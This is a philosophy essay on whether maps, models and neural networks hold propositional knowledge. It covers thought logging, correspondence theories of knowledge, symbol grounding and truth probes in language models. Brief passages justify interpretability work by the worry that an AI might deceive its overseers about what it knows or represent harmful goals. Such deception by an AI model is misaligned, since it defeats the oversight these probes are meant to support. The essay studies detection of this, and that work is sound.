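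The weakest part of Camp's case seems to be the claim that the chart is not asymmetrical. Swapping the names in "Ann teaches Ben" changes what the sentence says. The order in which someone writes the names on the chart makes no difference, and Ann's being to the left of Ben is the same arrangement as Ben's being to her right. But a name and a seat do seem to play different roles, much like a predicate and its subject. Greenberg observes that a map marker's type expresses a property while its position picks out the object that has the property, which preserves the basic structure of saying something about a thing.

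Sentences are recursive because they can contain other sentences, as in "Carla believes that Ann hopes that Ben will move". The chart has nothing like this, but other maps come closer. On a computer map of a city, the icon for a building may open into a plan of its rooms. Camp also describes a map of diseases on which hue shows the most common disease in each region, saturation shows how frequent it is, and texture shows how reliable the evidence for the other two is. She argues that this layering comes from what the markers mean and not from a general rule for nesting one map inside another.

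Camp's four features can occur separately. A family tree is digital, asymmetrical and recursive, but it isn't universal, because its branches can only represent descent. Her features suggest that a format can be more or less like a proposition, and she isn't trying to draw a sharp line between maps and language.

### Maps as layers of predicates

Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi defended the opposite view in 1999. They treated each region of a map as something like a name for a region of the world, and each colour as a predicate. If blue stands for water, colouring a region blue is like saying the corresponding place is water. The blue parts of the map form a layer, which is true if every place shown in blue is water and no other place on the map is. The map is true if all its layers are true, as with sentences joined by "and".

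In *Predication and cartographic representation*, Rescorla accepts this condition for a layer but argues that its second half shows that a map's colours and symbols are not predicates. The sentence "Paris is a capital" implies nothing about Lyon, but if a map marks mountains with a symbol, a place without the symbol seems to have no mountains. He argues that using the symbol isn't predication if the places without it help determine whether the layer is true.

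The objection is weaker than it looks, because a missing symbol doesn't always mean that something is absent. Futility Closet's short article *Maps and Symbols* (2022) points out that if a map shows only some national capitals, we don't conclude that the others don't exist. Camp's example is a sketch map to a party that marks one petrol station beside an important turning. Nobody would take it to mean that there are no others on the way. Sentences can also suggest that something is absent. If someone asks who came to dinner and hears "Ann and Ben", they will assume that nobody else did. Greenberg thinks that whether we expect a map to mark everything of a given kind depends largely on how formal the map is. He can represent both readings by changing one word in his theory, so that a place has a property *if* the map marks it there, on the looser reading, or *if and only if* the map marks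 it there, on the stricter one.

Camp has a better objection. Suppose we print the water and forest layers on separate sheets and lay them side by side. If both sheets are true, joining them with "and" gives a truth, but we can't see whether the river runs along the edge of the forest until we put one sheet on top of the other. Casati and Varzi could fairly reply that two separate sheets don't make a map, because regions that touch in the world must also touch on the map. But then placing the layers in a shared space combines them in a way that "and" does not.

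Camp nevertheless grants that Casati and Varzi, and Pratt, are largely right about when the maps they consider are true. Her argument is compatible with the propositional account of knowledge, since knowing could be a relation to a true proposition even if the knower doesn't store it as a sentence. It is a stronger objection to the view that rational thought requires a language-like medium. In *Thinking with maps* (2007), she had already asked whether thought could occur in maps, as research on animals seemed to suggest. In *Mapping content* (2025), Schwartz and Fresco argue that the cognitive maps mammals use to find their way differ from beliefs and desires in not involving concepts.

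### Are maps true or only accurate?

Tim Crane argued in 2009 that pictures can't have propositional content because truth is absolute, whereas pictures can only be more or less accurate. The same argument would apply to maps. Camp agrees that truth and accuracy differ, but doesn't think the difference clearly separates maps from sentences. People do call maps true or false, more readily than they do pictures, and they often call a long book accurate rather than true.

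King (2024), in *The Contents of Maps*, notes that people say they believe or doubt a map, say they expect maps to tell the truth, and have called one Mercator map of the world "a total lie". King takes this as evidence that maps have contents, and asks what kind of thing those contents are.

Ordinary talk is not a very reliable guide to whether a map is accurate. The Mercator projection enlarges countries far from the equator but preserves local shapes. Greenberg holds that a map is accurate or inaccurate relative to a system for reading maps, just as a sentence is true or false in a language. On this view, a Mercator map can be perfectly accurate, and someone who concludes from it that Greenland is as big as Africa has misread it.

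By Greenberg's definition, a map is either accurate or inaccurate. The good map of four towns put B 41 km from A when the true distance was 40 km, so it was strictly inaccurate, as was the map that swapped two of the towns. If a map's content is a set of possible worlds, neither map's set contains the actual world, and we can't tell from the sets alone that the first map was much better.

A propositional philosopher can still rank the good map higher by allowing each distance an error of, say, 2 km, or by measuring how far the actual world is from the nearest possible world that each map fits. Both methods need a measure of error, as the model-based account does. Once both accounts have one, it matters little whether we call the good map true or merely accurate.

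King's question about what maps express is harder to settle. Fitts (2020), in *Iconic Propositions*, quotes an earlier remark by King that maps, diagrams and perhaps pictures have contents, which need an account similar to his account of sentences. On that account, propositions represent the world only because minds do. Fitts concludes that if minds represent some things in sentences and others in models, there may be two kinds of proposition. Propositions of the second kind would be properties that a mind has when it models the world, and they would resemble what they represent.

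A simpler view is that sentences and maps express the same propositions in different formats. Fitts worries that this leaves nothing to determine what a proposition is. The proposition that snow is white could be the set of worlds where snow is white, or the function that assigns "true" to those worlds and "false" to the rest, and we could have no evidence for one over the other. This seems harmless if sets of worlds are only a way of describing content, much as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It is more serious for someone who thinks the sets are what people believe. If there are two kinds of proposition, knowledge from a map could still be propositional, but only because "proposition" now covers something much like a map.

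### Models that nobody can put into words

Nobody knows how to read most of the numbers in a neural network the way we read a seating chart. In arguing for reasoning in models, Ngo pointed out that a network may contain a great deal of knowledge that we can't extract just by looking at its weights. A weight of 0.3 doesn't imply that anything in the world has the value 0.3. Wentworth replied that such models are richer than anything we *know how* to express in propositions. Even if we did know how, the propositions would be very long, but that doesn't make the models inexpressible.

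Wentworth is right that our ignorance doesn't show that translation is impossible, but we also need to say what would count as a translation. We could write a sentence for every weight, such as "Weight 7 is 0.3", and someone could rebuild the network from these sentences. But they would describe the network, and the knowledge we want to express is about Paris. We could also point at a map and say "Paris is laid out like this". That sentence expresses everything on the map, but only to people who can already read the map. A useful translation would give us sentences about the world that we could understand without studying the network.

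We don't yet know whether a whole neural network can be restated in sentences. Some parts may carry information, about Paris for example, that someone could put into a sentence. Others may do something useful that we have no words for. Chalmers has proposed a research programme that would show how much of a network can be restated this way.

### Logging an AI system's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or thinking that there is a 50% chance that it is. He thinks researchers need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If we discover that "kill" and "humans" are active, we still don't know whether the system is representing that it should kill humans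 or that it shouldn't. We also need to know the attitude, because a system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

The main challenge Chalmers sets is thought logging, which means producing a running list of an AI system's attitudes from a description of its computations and, where necessary, facts about its environment. In his example, a chess program's log records that it has the goal of winning, gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes that Paris is a capital arguably also believes that Paris is a capital or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

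The idea goes back to David Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all these facts about a person, but researchers can inspect nearly everything a neural network computes. Current methods still fall well short of producing a thought log. Probes usually test for propositions researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, can find features nobody was looking for, but these mostly represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions. Reasoning that a language model writes out is already in sentences, but it is often incomplete or wrong about how the model reached its answer.

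Because not everything in a brain or network looks like an attitude to a sentence, Chalmers includes what he calls generalized propositional attitudes. A mouse with a map-like representation of places counts as endorsing a content, which we could describe as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure. Even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. On Chalmers's account, a system doesn't need a mind to have these attitudes, so researchers can use the method without first settling whether AI systems have minds. He also expects some contents to need new notation because our language can't express them.

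Counting a map's content as a proposition preserves the claim that whenever a system represents the world as being some way, there is a content that can be true or false. Someone who wants the propositional account to claim only this can accept the mouse's map as an example. But it gives up the stronger claim that what a system accepts always has the structure of a sentence, and defenders of the model-based account don't need to deny the weaker one. Chalmers admits that it is perhaps a stretch to use the term "propositional attitude" for attitudes to things that aren't propositions. If the content of the mouse's map is a spatial structure, the two accounts differ mainly over whether to call that structure a proposition.

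A thought log could also miss information that helps predict what a system will do. When surveyors corrected the position of one town, the log for the robot with the map would show 99 distances changing together. The log for a robot that stored its distances separately would show the same changes if someone had updated all of them. But after a later correction, only the second robot could have some distances corrected and others not. Chalmers suggests that an ideal log would also record the mechanisms behind each attitude, and such a record could reveal this difference.

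## What turns a match with the world into knowledge

With a complete thought log, we could see how an AI system represents the world and check how well the representation fits, but that might not settle whether the system knows anything. Defenders of the propositional account deny that a lucky true belief is knowledge, and a representation can also be accurate by luck. A more basic worry for the model-based account is that so many things match the world in some way that fit may not distinguish a knower from a rock.

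### Rocks and recordings

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint raised this worry in a series of essays, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021). He wanted to say in purely physical terms what it is for knowledge to build up inside something. He gave a practical reason in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). If a robot vacuum cleaner had worked out a good deal of human psychology, its owner might want to switch it off. One that had merely stored videos of people would be less alarming, even if a clever viewer could learn psychology from them. Flint wanted to tell the two apart by looking inside the machine, because a deceptive one might give false answers about what it knew.

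He concluded that correspondence with the world can't be what makes something knowledge, because almost everything has it. Light from the Earth alters the surface of a rock in orbit, so the rock's state depends very slightly on what people are doing. A camera that records a street all day stores far more detail than the residents remember, yet neither the rock nor the recording seems to know anything.

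Perhaps knowledge also requires the ability to predict. Flint replies that a chemistry textbook contains knowledge but predicts nothing by itself. However, the textbook doesn't know the chemistry it contains, so the ability to predict could still be a requirement for knowing something.

Someone might instead consider the textbook together with a decoder, something that can read it and make predictions from it. But a superintelligent decoder might work out chemistry from an ordinary rock, and the rock would then contain as much knowledge as the textbook. We could avoid this by saying that things contain knowledge only for a particular recipient, so that the textbook contains chemistry for us and the rock doesn't. Flint objects that people might, with enough time, learn to decode very unpromising objects, and that a careful account of a battle seems objectively different from a book of careless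 stories about it, whoever reads them.

The second objection conflates accuracy with availability. A book's accuracy about the battle doesn't depend on the reader, but the work needed to learn from it does. The first objection shows only that availability comes in degrees. A student can learn chemistry from a textbook in a year, but might need many lifetimes to learn it from a rock. Flint suspects that knowledge is evidence organised and compressed into a form that helps with planning for many different goals, though he hasn't found a general description of that form.

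### Two thermometers

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one thing's state reveals about another's. It is the average amount by which learning the state of Y reduces our uncertainty about X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X) is our uncertainty about X before we look at Y, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. We measure both in bits. If something has two possible states, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty is

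−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

For a fair coin this comes to exactly 1 bit.

Suppose that a room is equally likely to be hot or cold, and that a simple thermometer shows "hot" or "cold" and is right 90% of the time in either case. Before we look, our uncertainty is 1 bit. If the thermometer shows "hot", the room is hot with probability 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.

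The calculation is the same if it shows "cold". The thermometer therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the room.

A second thermometer, which is wrong 90% of the time, also carries 0.53 bits. When it shows "hot", the room is hot with probability 0.1, which only swaps the two terms in the sum. A thermometer that is right half the time carries no information, and one that is always wrong carries a full bit, as much as one that is always right. Mutual information doesn't distinguish truth from error because it measures what someone could work out if they already knew how the readings were related to the room. Someone who knew that the second thermometer was usually wrong would read "hot" as cold and be right 90% of the time.

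Measuring usefulness instead of information doesn't automatically distinguish the two thermometers. David Blackwell proved in 1953 that one measurement is at least as useful as another for every goal exactly when further processing, which may add noise, can turn the first's readings into the second's. Swapping the labels turns either thermometer into the other, so they are equally useful for every goal. But this assumes a user who knows how each thermometer behaves and responds in the best possible way. A heater that comes on whenever the display shows "cold" can't adjust, so it does the right thing 90% of the time with the first thermometer and 10% with the second.

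Mutual information may also be less common than Flint supposed. A reader of the series pointed out that in cryptography, combining a message with a random key of the same length produces a result that reveals nothing about the message to someone without the key. Similarly, the surface of the rock depends on many influences besides the Earth, and unless we know them, its state may reveal very little about human affairs. This weakens the example of the rock, but the camera's recording still carries a lot of information without knowing anything.

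### Dretske's stricter kind of information

The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so that it cannot be false. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he says that a signal carries the information that a room is hot only if the probability that the room is hot is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. A thermometer that is right 90% of the time never meets this standard, even when its reading is correct.

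One of his reasons for insisting on certainty was that information should survive copying. Suppose 90% reliability were enough. A copy might be 91% reliable about the original, and a copy of that copy 91% reliable about the first copy. The second copy might then be only 83% reliable about the original, which is below the threshold, so the information would be lost even though each step had passed it on.

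The signal must also depend on the fact by some regular law. Dretske's thermometer reads 72°F because his room is at 72°F. If your room happens to be at 72°F too, the reading also matches your room but carries no information about it, because the reading would have been the same if your room had been colder.

Dretske then defined knowledge, at least of things we perceive, as belief caused by information. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know it, even though your belief is true. This definition excludes Gettier's cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true by luck, because a person can have good reasons to believe something false but can't have the information that it is true.

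Requiring a probability of 1 seems impossibly strict, since any instrument might break or be tampered with. Dretske answered that we treat some conditions as fixed when we ask what a signal carries, and he admitted that deciding which ones involves a practical choice. Safety theorists face a similar choice when they decide which possibilities count as nearby.

### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem that also applies to the definition of fit. Bertrand Russell had recently argued that, apart from what we perceive, we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman explains that two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. For example, we could draw a dot for each person in a group and join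 the dots of people who know each other. If Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Carla, Carla knows David, David knows Ann, and no other pair know each other, the drawing is a ring of four dots.

We can define a relation among a spoon, the Moon, the city of Lyon and the number seven that holds between the spoon and the Moon, the Moon and Lyon, Lyon and seven, and seven and the spoon, and between no other pairs. These four things then have the same structure as the four people. We can do this with any collection that has the right number of members. So if we say only that the world contains *some* relation with a given structure, we say almost nothing except how many things there are.

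As Votsis explains in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Newman's objection went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985. Votsis defends Russell, arguing that Newman did not show claims about structure to be uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for.

Newman thought that a statement about structure is important only if it concerns a definite relation. The map of four towns meets this condition because we compared distances on the ground with distances between the stored pairs of numbers. Once we have fixed both relations, most sets of numbers don't fit. But somebody had to choose those relations, and a defender of the model-based account needs to explain what makes them right for the robot itself.

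Calling the relation causal isn't enough. Newman pointed out that if we know nothing about a causal relation except its structure, the word "causal" adds nothing. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* extends the problem to every theory that explains perception by its causes. It argues that such theories must give up at least one of three claims: that objects independent of our minds make our perceptual judgements true, that our concepts refer to what those objects are like in themselves, or that experience gives us knowledge of what they are like in themselves. Giving up the last two might matter little for a map, since a robot can deliver parcels without knowing what space is like in itself.

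Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, defends language models against Newman's objection. We can picture a network's activations for a word as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows is a standard measure for comparing two words. Søgaard argues that because this measure is fixed, a match between the network and the world isn't trivial. But we also need to fix the relation among things in the world, because otherwise we could invent one to match the relation inside the network. He adds that networks match the world only partially, while Newman was concerned with perfect matches. This doesn't help, since a partial match is easier to get by accident than a perfect one.

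The reply works much better when we compare a network with something researchers obtained independently, such as a second network trained on images. Both sets of distances are then fixed in advance. Ten words and ten kinds of picture can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, but a successful pairing has to roughly match all 45 distances at once. Two unrelated sets of distances would be very unlikely to allow this.

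### Use and function

The robot's use of its map supplies the relations that Newman's objection requires. The robot chooses its route based on the distances between its stored numbers, and the distances on the ground determine how far it has to drive. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose view Søgaard discusses, calls a correspondence exploitable when a system responds to a relation among its own states and the matching relation in the world matters to the system. For the states to have content, Shea also requires the correspondence to play a direct part in explaining how well the system performs. Frances Egan objects that we may count an explanation as direct because we find it simplest, which seems a poor basis for facts about content.

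*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) proposes a test to separate a model that guides action from a mere recording. In its example, a go-kart's computer uses a camera to plan for a right turn. If we magically replaced the turn with a left one at the last moment, the go-kart would take the left turn badly, and worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall would do equally well either way. Adding a hard drive that records everything would give the simpler go-kart a lot of information but would not change how it did on the test.

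Flint rejected this definition too, because a ship might sink after its crew has drawn an accurate map of a coast but before anyone uses it. Knowledge seems to have been building up on board, although it never affected what anyone did. However, we can require that a representation be available to guide action when needed, as Piccinini and Hetherington do. The crew would have used the map if they had needed to sail back at night, and it would have led them aground if the coast had been replaced with a different one. Flint's test leaves this out because it covers only the tasks that the crew actually carried out.

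Use alone doesn't explain how a system can be wrong most of the time. Suppose we connect the usually wrong thermometer to a heater that comes on when the display shows "hot". The room stays comfortable, and we could say either that the display is usually false or that, for this heater, "hot" means cold. If a state always means whatever would make its use succeed, no state could be usually false.

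Many philosophers therefore appeal to a state's function, meaning what it is for. On Dretske's account, a child acquires the concept of a bird when teaching produces an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state fails to perform its function, and the child has a false belief. That function doesn't cover everything present in the lessons. All water contains oxygen, but a child who has learned to recognise water hasn't learned to recognise oxygen, and we could show this by testing the child on rust. But if the aeroplane would also have fooled the child during the lessons, it isn't clear why the state's function is to detect birds rather than birds or aeroplanes.

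The function of a language model's states is even less clear. If their function is to predict text, a state that helps the network repeat a popular falsehood performs it well. But Søgaard notes that developers also select models for their capabilities, which may give the states another function. If people keep a model because it answers questions correctly, the same state performs its function badly. Function explains how a state can be mistaken, but we can't use it to judge a chatbot until we decide which stage of the chatbot's development determines the function of its states.

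### Can a model fit by luck?

A map could be right by accident even if a system uses it for exactly its intended purpose. One reader of Flint's essays imagined a dot drawn at random on a map that happens to mark an object's true position. The reader was willing to say that the map then contains knowledge, because we could judge an inscription on a rock from space in the same way without knowing how it got there. We could judge whether the inscription was accurate, but accuracy isn't enough if knowledge excludes lucky guesses.

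A detailed map is very unlikely to be accurate by chance. In a region 100 km square, a random dot has one chance in 10,000 of landing in the right square kilometre. If someone placed a hundred dots at random for a hundred towns, the chance of getting them all right would be one in 10⁴⁰⁰. So when a detailed model fits the world, that is excellent evidence that something about the world shaped it.

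A match can still be lucky in another way. Suppose a builder uses the same plans for two housing estates. Someone surveys the east estate, loads the map into a delivery robot, and sends the robot to the west estate by mistake. The map fits, and the robot delivers every parcel. But does it know its way around the west estate? Like Dretske's thermometer, the map depends on one place and only happens to match the other. If workers had closed a street in the west estate, the map would have been the same.

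The map in this case fits the west estate and the robot uses it, so a defender of the model-based account must either say that the robot knows its way around or add a condition about the map's origin. The second option seems better, at least before the robot's first delivery. After that, the origin matters less and less. Each time the robot turns a corner, its sensors could reveal an error in the map. If the robot would have corrected such an error, its continued use of the map depends on the west estate after all. Dretske similarly allows that a belief that began without the right information can become knowledge if such information later sustains it.

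With this condition, the model-based account resembles the propositional account more closely. Fit takes the place of truth, and a suitable connection with the world takes the place of justification or reliability. But requiring a suitable history means that two identical systems can differ in what they know. Søgaard uses a similar consequence against philosophers who think that chatbots can refer to things but that networks trained only to predict text can't. If developers train such a network further on conversations, and it is already so good that the training changes nothing, the resulting chatbot has exactly the same parameters as the original network. On these philosophers' view, the chatbot would still refer to things and the original network wouldn't.

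Søgaard finds this absurd. It would be absurd if we were explaining what the two networks can do, because they can do exactly the same things. It is less absurd if we are asking whether their success was an accident. A perfect forgery may be physically identical to a genuine banknote, but it isn't money because of its history.

### Learning about the world from text

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because its training gives it only the form of language. They imagined an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable two people use to send each other messages, and learns to imitate one of them. When the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it doesn't know what the words stand for. The example is less persuasive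 as a prediction about today's chatbots, which have learned from far more text and can give plenty of advice about bears, but it still raises the question of what connects their words to bears.

Søgaard distinguishes syntax, the patterns in which words occur, from inferential and referential meaning. Inferential meaning concerns relations between pieces of language, such as the inference from "She bought a car" to "She bought a vehicle". Referential meaning connects words to things. Some philosophers accept that language models learn inferential meaning but deny that they learn referential meaning.

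Søgaard bases his argument on experiments in which researchers matched the representations of two networks without telling a computer which items belonged together. A network arranges the words of a language in a space, with "dog" near "cat" and far from "Tuesday". If the words of another language form nearly the same shape, a computer can rotate one shape onto the other and match words to their translations. Researchers have also found similar shapes in networks trained on images and in recordings of brain activity. Søgaard argues that these results would not have been possible if language models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning.

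A match between two languages doesn't show that either network is connected to the world. "Dog" and "Hund" could match just because English and German speakers draw similar inferences about dogs. A match between words and images is better evidence, because photographs of dogs depend on dogs rather than on what people say about them. Even this match shows only that someone who finds the right rotation can make the connection, not that the language model has already made it. Søgaard claims only what he calls weak referential meaning, which is a match with another representation of the world rather than with the world itself.

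Søgaard also argues that learning from the right texts isn't enough to give a model's words their meaning. Two networks with different random starting points could both train on the sentence "Benny slams the door" and learn to fill in its last word. One might do this by connecting slamming with doors, and the other by connecting Benny with doors. Only the first would have learned anything useful about slamming. Søgaard therefore thinks that the meaning of a model's words depends both on its internal structure and on its connections to the people who wrote the text.

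The opposing view holds that these connections belong to the writers alone. The symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is how to connect symbols that a system handles according to their form to what they stand for. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argue that language models avoid this problem instead of solving it. People connect words to things by perceiving and acting, by using reliable channels of information, and by answering to one another for what they say. A language model works with text in which people have already made these connections. On this view, the model learns only that people say Paris is the capital of France, and the human reader turns its output into a claim about Paris.

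Text can probably be part of a channel of information. If the Luxembourg Garden had been on the right bank, people would have written that it was, and a network trained on their writing would presumably have given a different answer. On Dretske's account, information survives any number of perfect copies. Real texts contain mistakes, so the chain from the facts to the network often falls short of his standard, but the same is true of what people learn from books. The chain fails completely when the writing doesn't depend on the facts. If everyone repeats the same false story about who designed the garden, the network will learn it, and would have learned it whoever the designer had been.

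*A Categorical Analysis* is right that the network depends on other people's work. But so does a historian who knows about ancient Rome, and we don't say that the historian has merely avoided the need for knowledge. The better argument is that the historian has at least seen buildings, rivers and people, while a network trained only on text has no direct contact with anything. The question is then whether contact with a few things could be enough to connect the rest to the world.

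### Images and tools

A few connections to the world may be enough to settle many others. Suppose a map has every distance right but no labels. The region it shows could be anywhere, and the map could be rotated or mirrored. Once someone identifies three towns that aren't in a straight line, the positions of all the others follow. Similarly, a network that has learned from text how thousands of things are related might need to see only some of them, though probably far more than three, because its arrangement of words is much less exact than a map.

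Some evidence suggests that training on images creates such connections. *A Categorical Analysis* describes experiments by Wu and colleagues in which a matching scene made a word easier for a network to predict, and the words that usually appear near it in text could not fully explain the improvement. Disabling the parts of the network that carried the cue from the scene made its predictions worse. The paper also reports that networks trained on images still differ from people in how they respond to what objects can be used for.

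Floridi and colleagues don't count this as grounding. A camera turns the scene into a digital file, so the network learns to connect one representation with another and never has access to the scene. But the brain also receives the scene only as signals from the eye. Floridi and colleagues answer that people consciously experience the world, whereas a network or robot only processes data. If grounding requires experience, adding cameras will never provide grounding. However, requiring experience is different from requiring dependence on the facts, and a photograph does depend on what was in front of the camera.

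Tools also change the connection. If the garden starts closing an hour earlier, the answer stored in a network's weights will be out of date, but a chatbot that looks up the hours on the garden's website can give an answer that depends on when the garden closes today. *A Categorical Analysis* treats what a tool returns as more content for the network to process. That is a fair description of a web search, but a system that acts can also discover its own mistakes. A program it wrote may crash, or a robot may find a wall where its map shows a street. The paper cites Carta and colleagues, who trained language models using feedback from acting in interactive environments, and it accepts that such systems match words to actions better within limited domains.

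## Tests of whether language models hold true beliefs

On the propositional account, a language model can know that Paris is the capital of France only if it believes it. Even if the model's words refer to Paris, something about the model must also count as accepting that proposition. *Language Without Propositions*, a January 2026 preprint, argues that nothing about current models counts as accepting a proposition, and that this is why they make things up. Researchers have looked inside models for states that distinguish true statements from false ones. Such a state would count against the preprint's argument, though it might not amount to a belief.

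### Tokens and truth

The preprint defines a hallucination as a failure to produce truthful output. To avoid falsehoods, it argues, a model would have to represent which statements are true, and this requires representing propositions, the things that are true or false. But models represent meaning at the level of tokens. The preprint calls this the truth representation problem. It distinguishes this from the truth source problem, which is that nobody has reliably marked the true statements in the training text. For example, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print more often than the correction. Even a model trained only on true statements could combine familiar words into a false one.

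Some of the preprint's best evidence comes from attempts to correct models. When De Cao and colleagues changed a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek", the model also became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model had stored each fact separately, the correction should not have affected its answer about Russia.

Models don't store facts separately, but beliefs don't require separate storage. People's memories also interfere with one another. The argument that models lack propositions because they process tokens is also weak. A model reads "Lyon is in Spain" one token at a time, but its activations at the last token depend on the whole sentence, so they could carry information about whether the sentence is true.

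Chalmers suggested that the middle layers of a network might combine concepts into propositions. The preprint replies that developers create the middle layer after the main training, through a series of imperfect corrections. This is wrong, because the middle layers are part of the network from the start and are trained with the rest. Experiments are needed to determine whether they register truth.

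### Four standards for belief

We can test whether someone thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice of bets. This works poorly with a language model because it can't receive winnings, but we can read and change its activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards for such a state, each a matter of degree.

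The standard of accuracy requires most of the marks to be right on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Beliefs can be false, but one reason for saying that a model has beliefs is to explain why it does so well, and only true beliefs would explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but it's hard to say which falsehoods a system should reasonably accept after reading most of the internet.

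Coherence requires the marks to fit together. A model that marks "Lyon is in France" as true should mark "Lyon is not in France" as false, and it should give the same mark to "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". We can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer won't give a high probability to both. However, a state that marked what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could also be fairly coherent.

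Uniformity means that one way of reading a model's internal representations works for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this requirement partly for our convenience. A model could represent truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be hard to read. A failure of uniformity is therefore weaker evidence against belief than a failure of coherence.

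The standard of use requires the model to rely on its internal representation of whether a sentence is true. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the model's activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards those that represent a sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, its advice depended on that representation.

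None of these standards concerns justification, so a model could meet all four and still lack knowledge.

### Training a truth probe

A probe multiplies a model's activations by numbers called weights. One simple way to choose the weights is to take the average activations for true statements and subtract the average for false statements. The result points from the typical false statement towards the typical true one.

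Suppose a model had only two activations at the end of each statement. The first would be high when the city and country in the statement are closely associated, and the second would be high when the statement is true.

| Statement | True? | Activations | Score from the narrow probe | Score from the broad probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | Yes | (2, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| Lyon is in Spain | No | (−2, −1) | −10 | −2 |
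| Lyon is not in France | No | (2, −1) | 6 | −2 |
| Lyon is not in Spain | Yes | (−2, 1) | −6 | 2 |

We build the narrow probe from only the two statements without "not". The difference between their activations is (2, 1) − (−2, −1) = (4, 2), so a statement's score is four times its first activation plus twice its second. If we read positive scores as true, the probe gets both of its training statements right and both negated statements wrong. In its training data, close association always coincided with truth, and the probe mainly learned to detect association.

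We build the broad probe from all four statements. The true ones now average (0, 1) and the false ones (0, −1), so the difference is (0, 2). The association cancels out, and the probe classifies every statement correctly. Real models have thousands of activations per token, and nobody knows in advance what they represent, so a researcher can't tell from a probe's weights which kind it is.

### Results from 2023

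Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail when the statements are negated. They rebuilt an earlier team's probes, which were small neural networks, on a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta. Probes trained on subjects such as animals, cities and inventions classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. When the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies were added to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlated with truth in their training data, but there was no good reason to call it belief.

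Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, got much better results by using very simple statements and training probes on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained only on statements comparing two numbers correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false.

They also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", their largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the likeliest statement a false one. False negated statements tended to be more probable than true ones. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements,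 so the truth probes must have picked up something other than likelihood.

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and had it label another. They added the direction to the model's activations for a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the statement as confidently as if its truth-value had changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction found by the usual way of training a probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about as accurately. So a probe can classify statements accurately without finding the direction the model relies on.

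This is evidence that the model uses the state, but only when labelling statements. It doesn't show that the same state would affect other outputs, such as advice about umbrellas. A direction trained on likely and unlikely text also worked surprisingly well in this test, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. Because they used only uncontroversial statements, they could not tell whether a model was representing what is true or what people commonly believe.

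### From early layers to middle layers

More recent work explains some of the trouble with negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four small models. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

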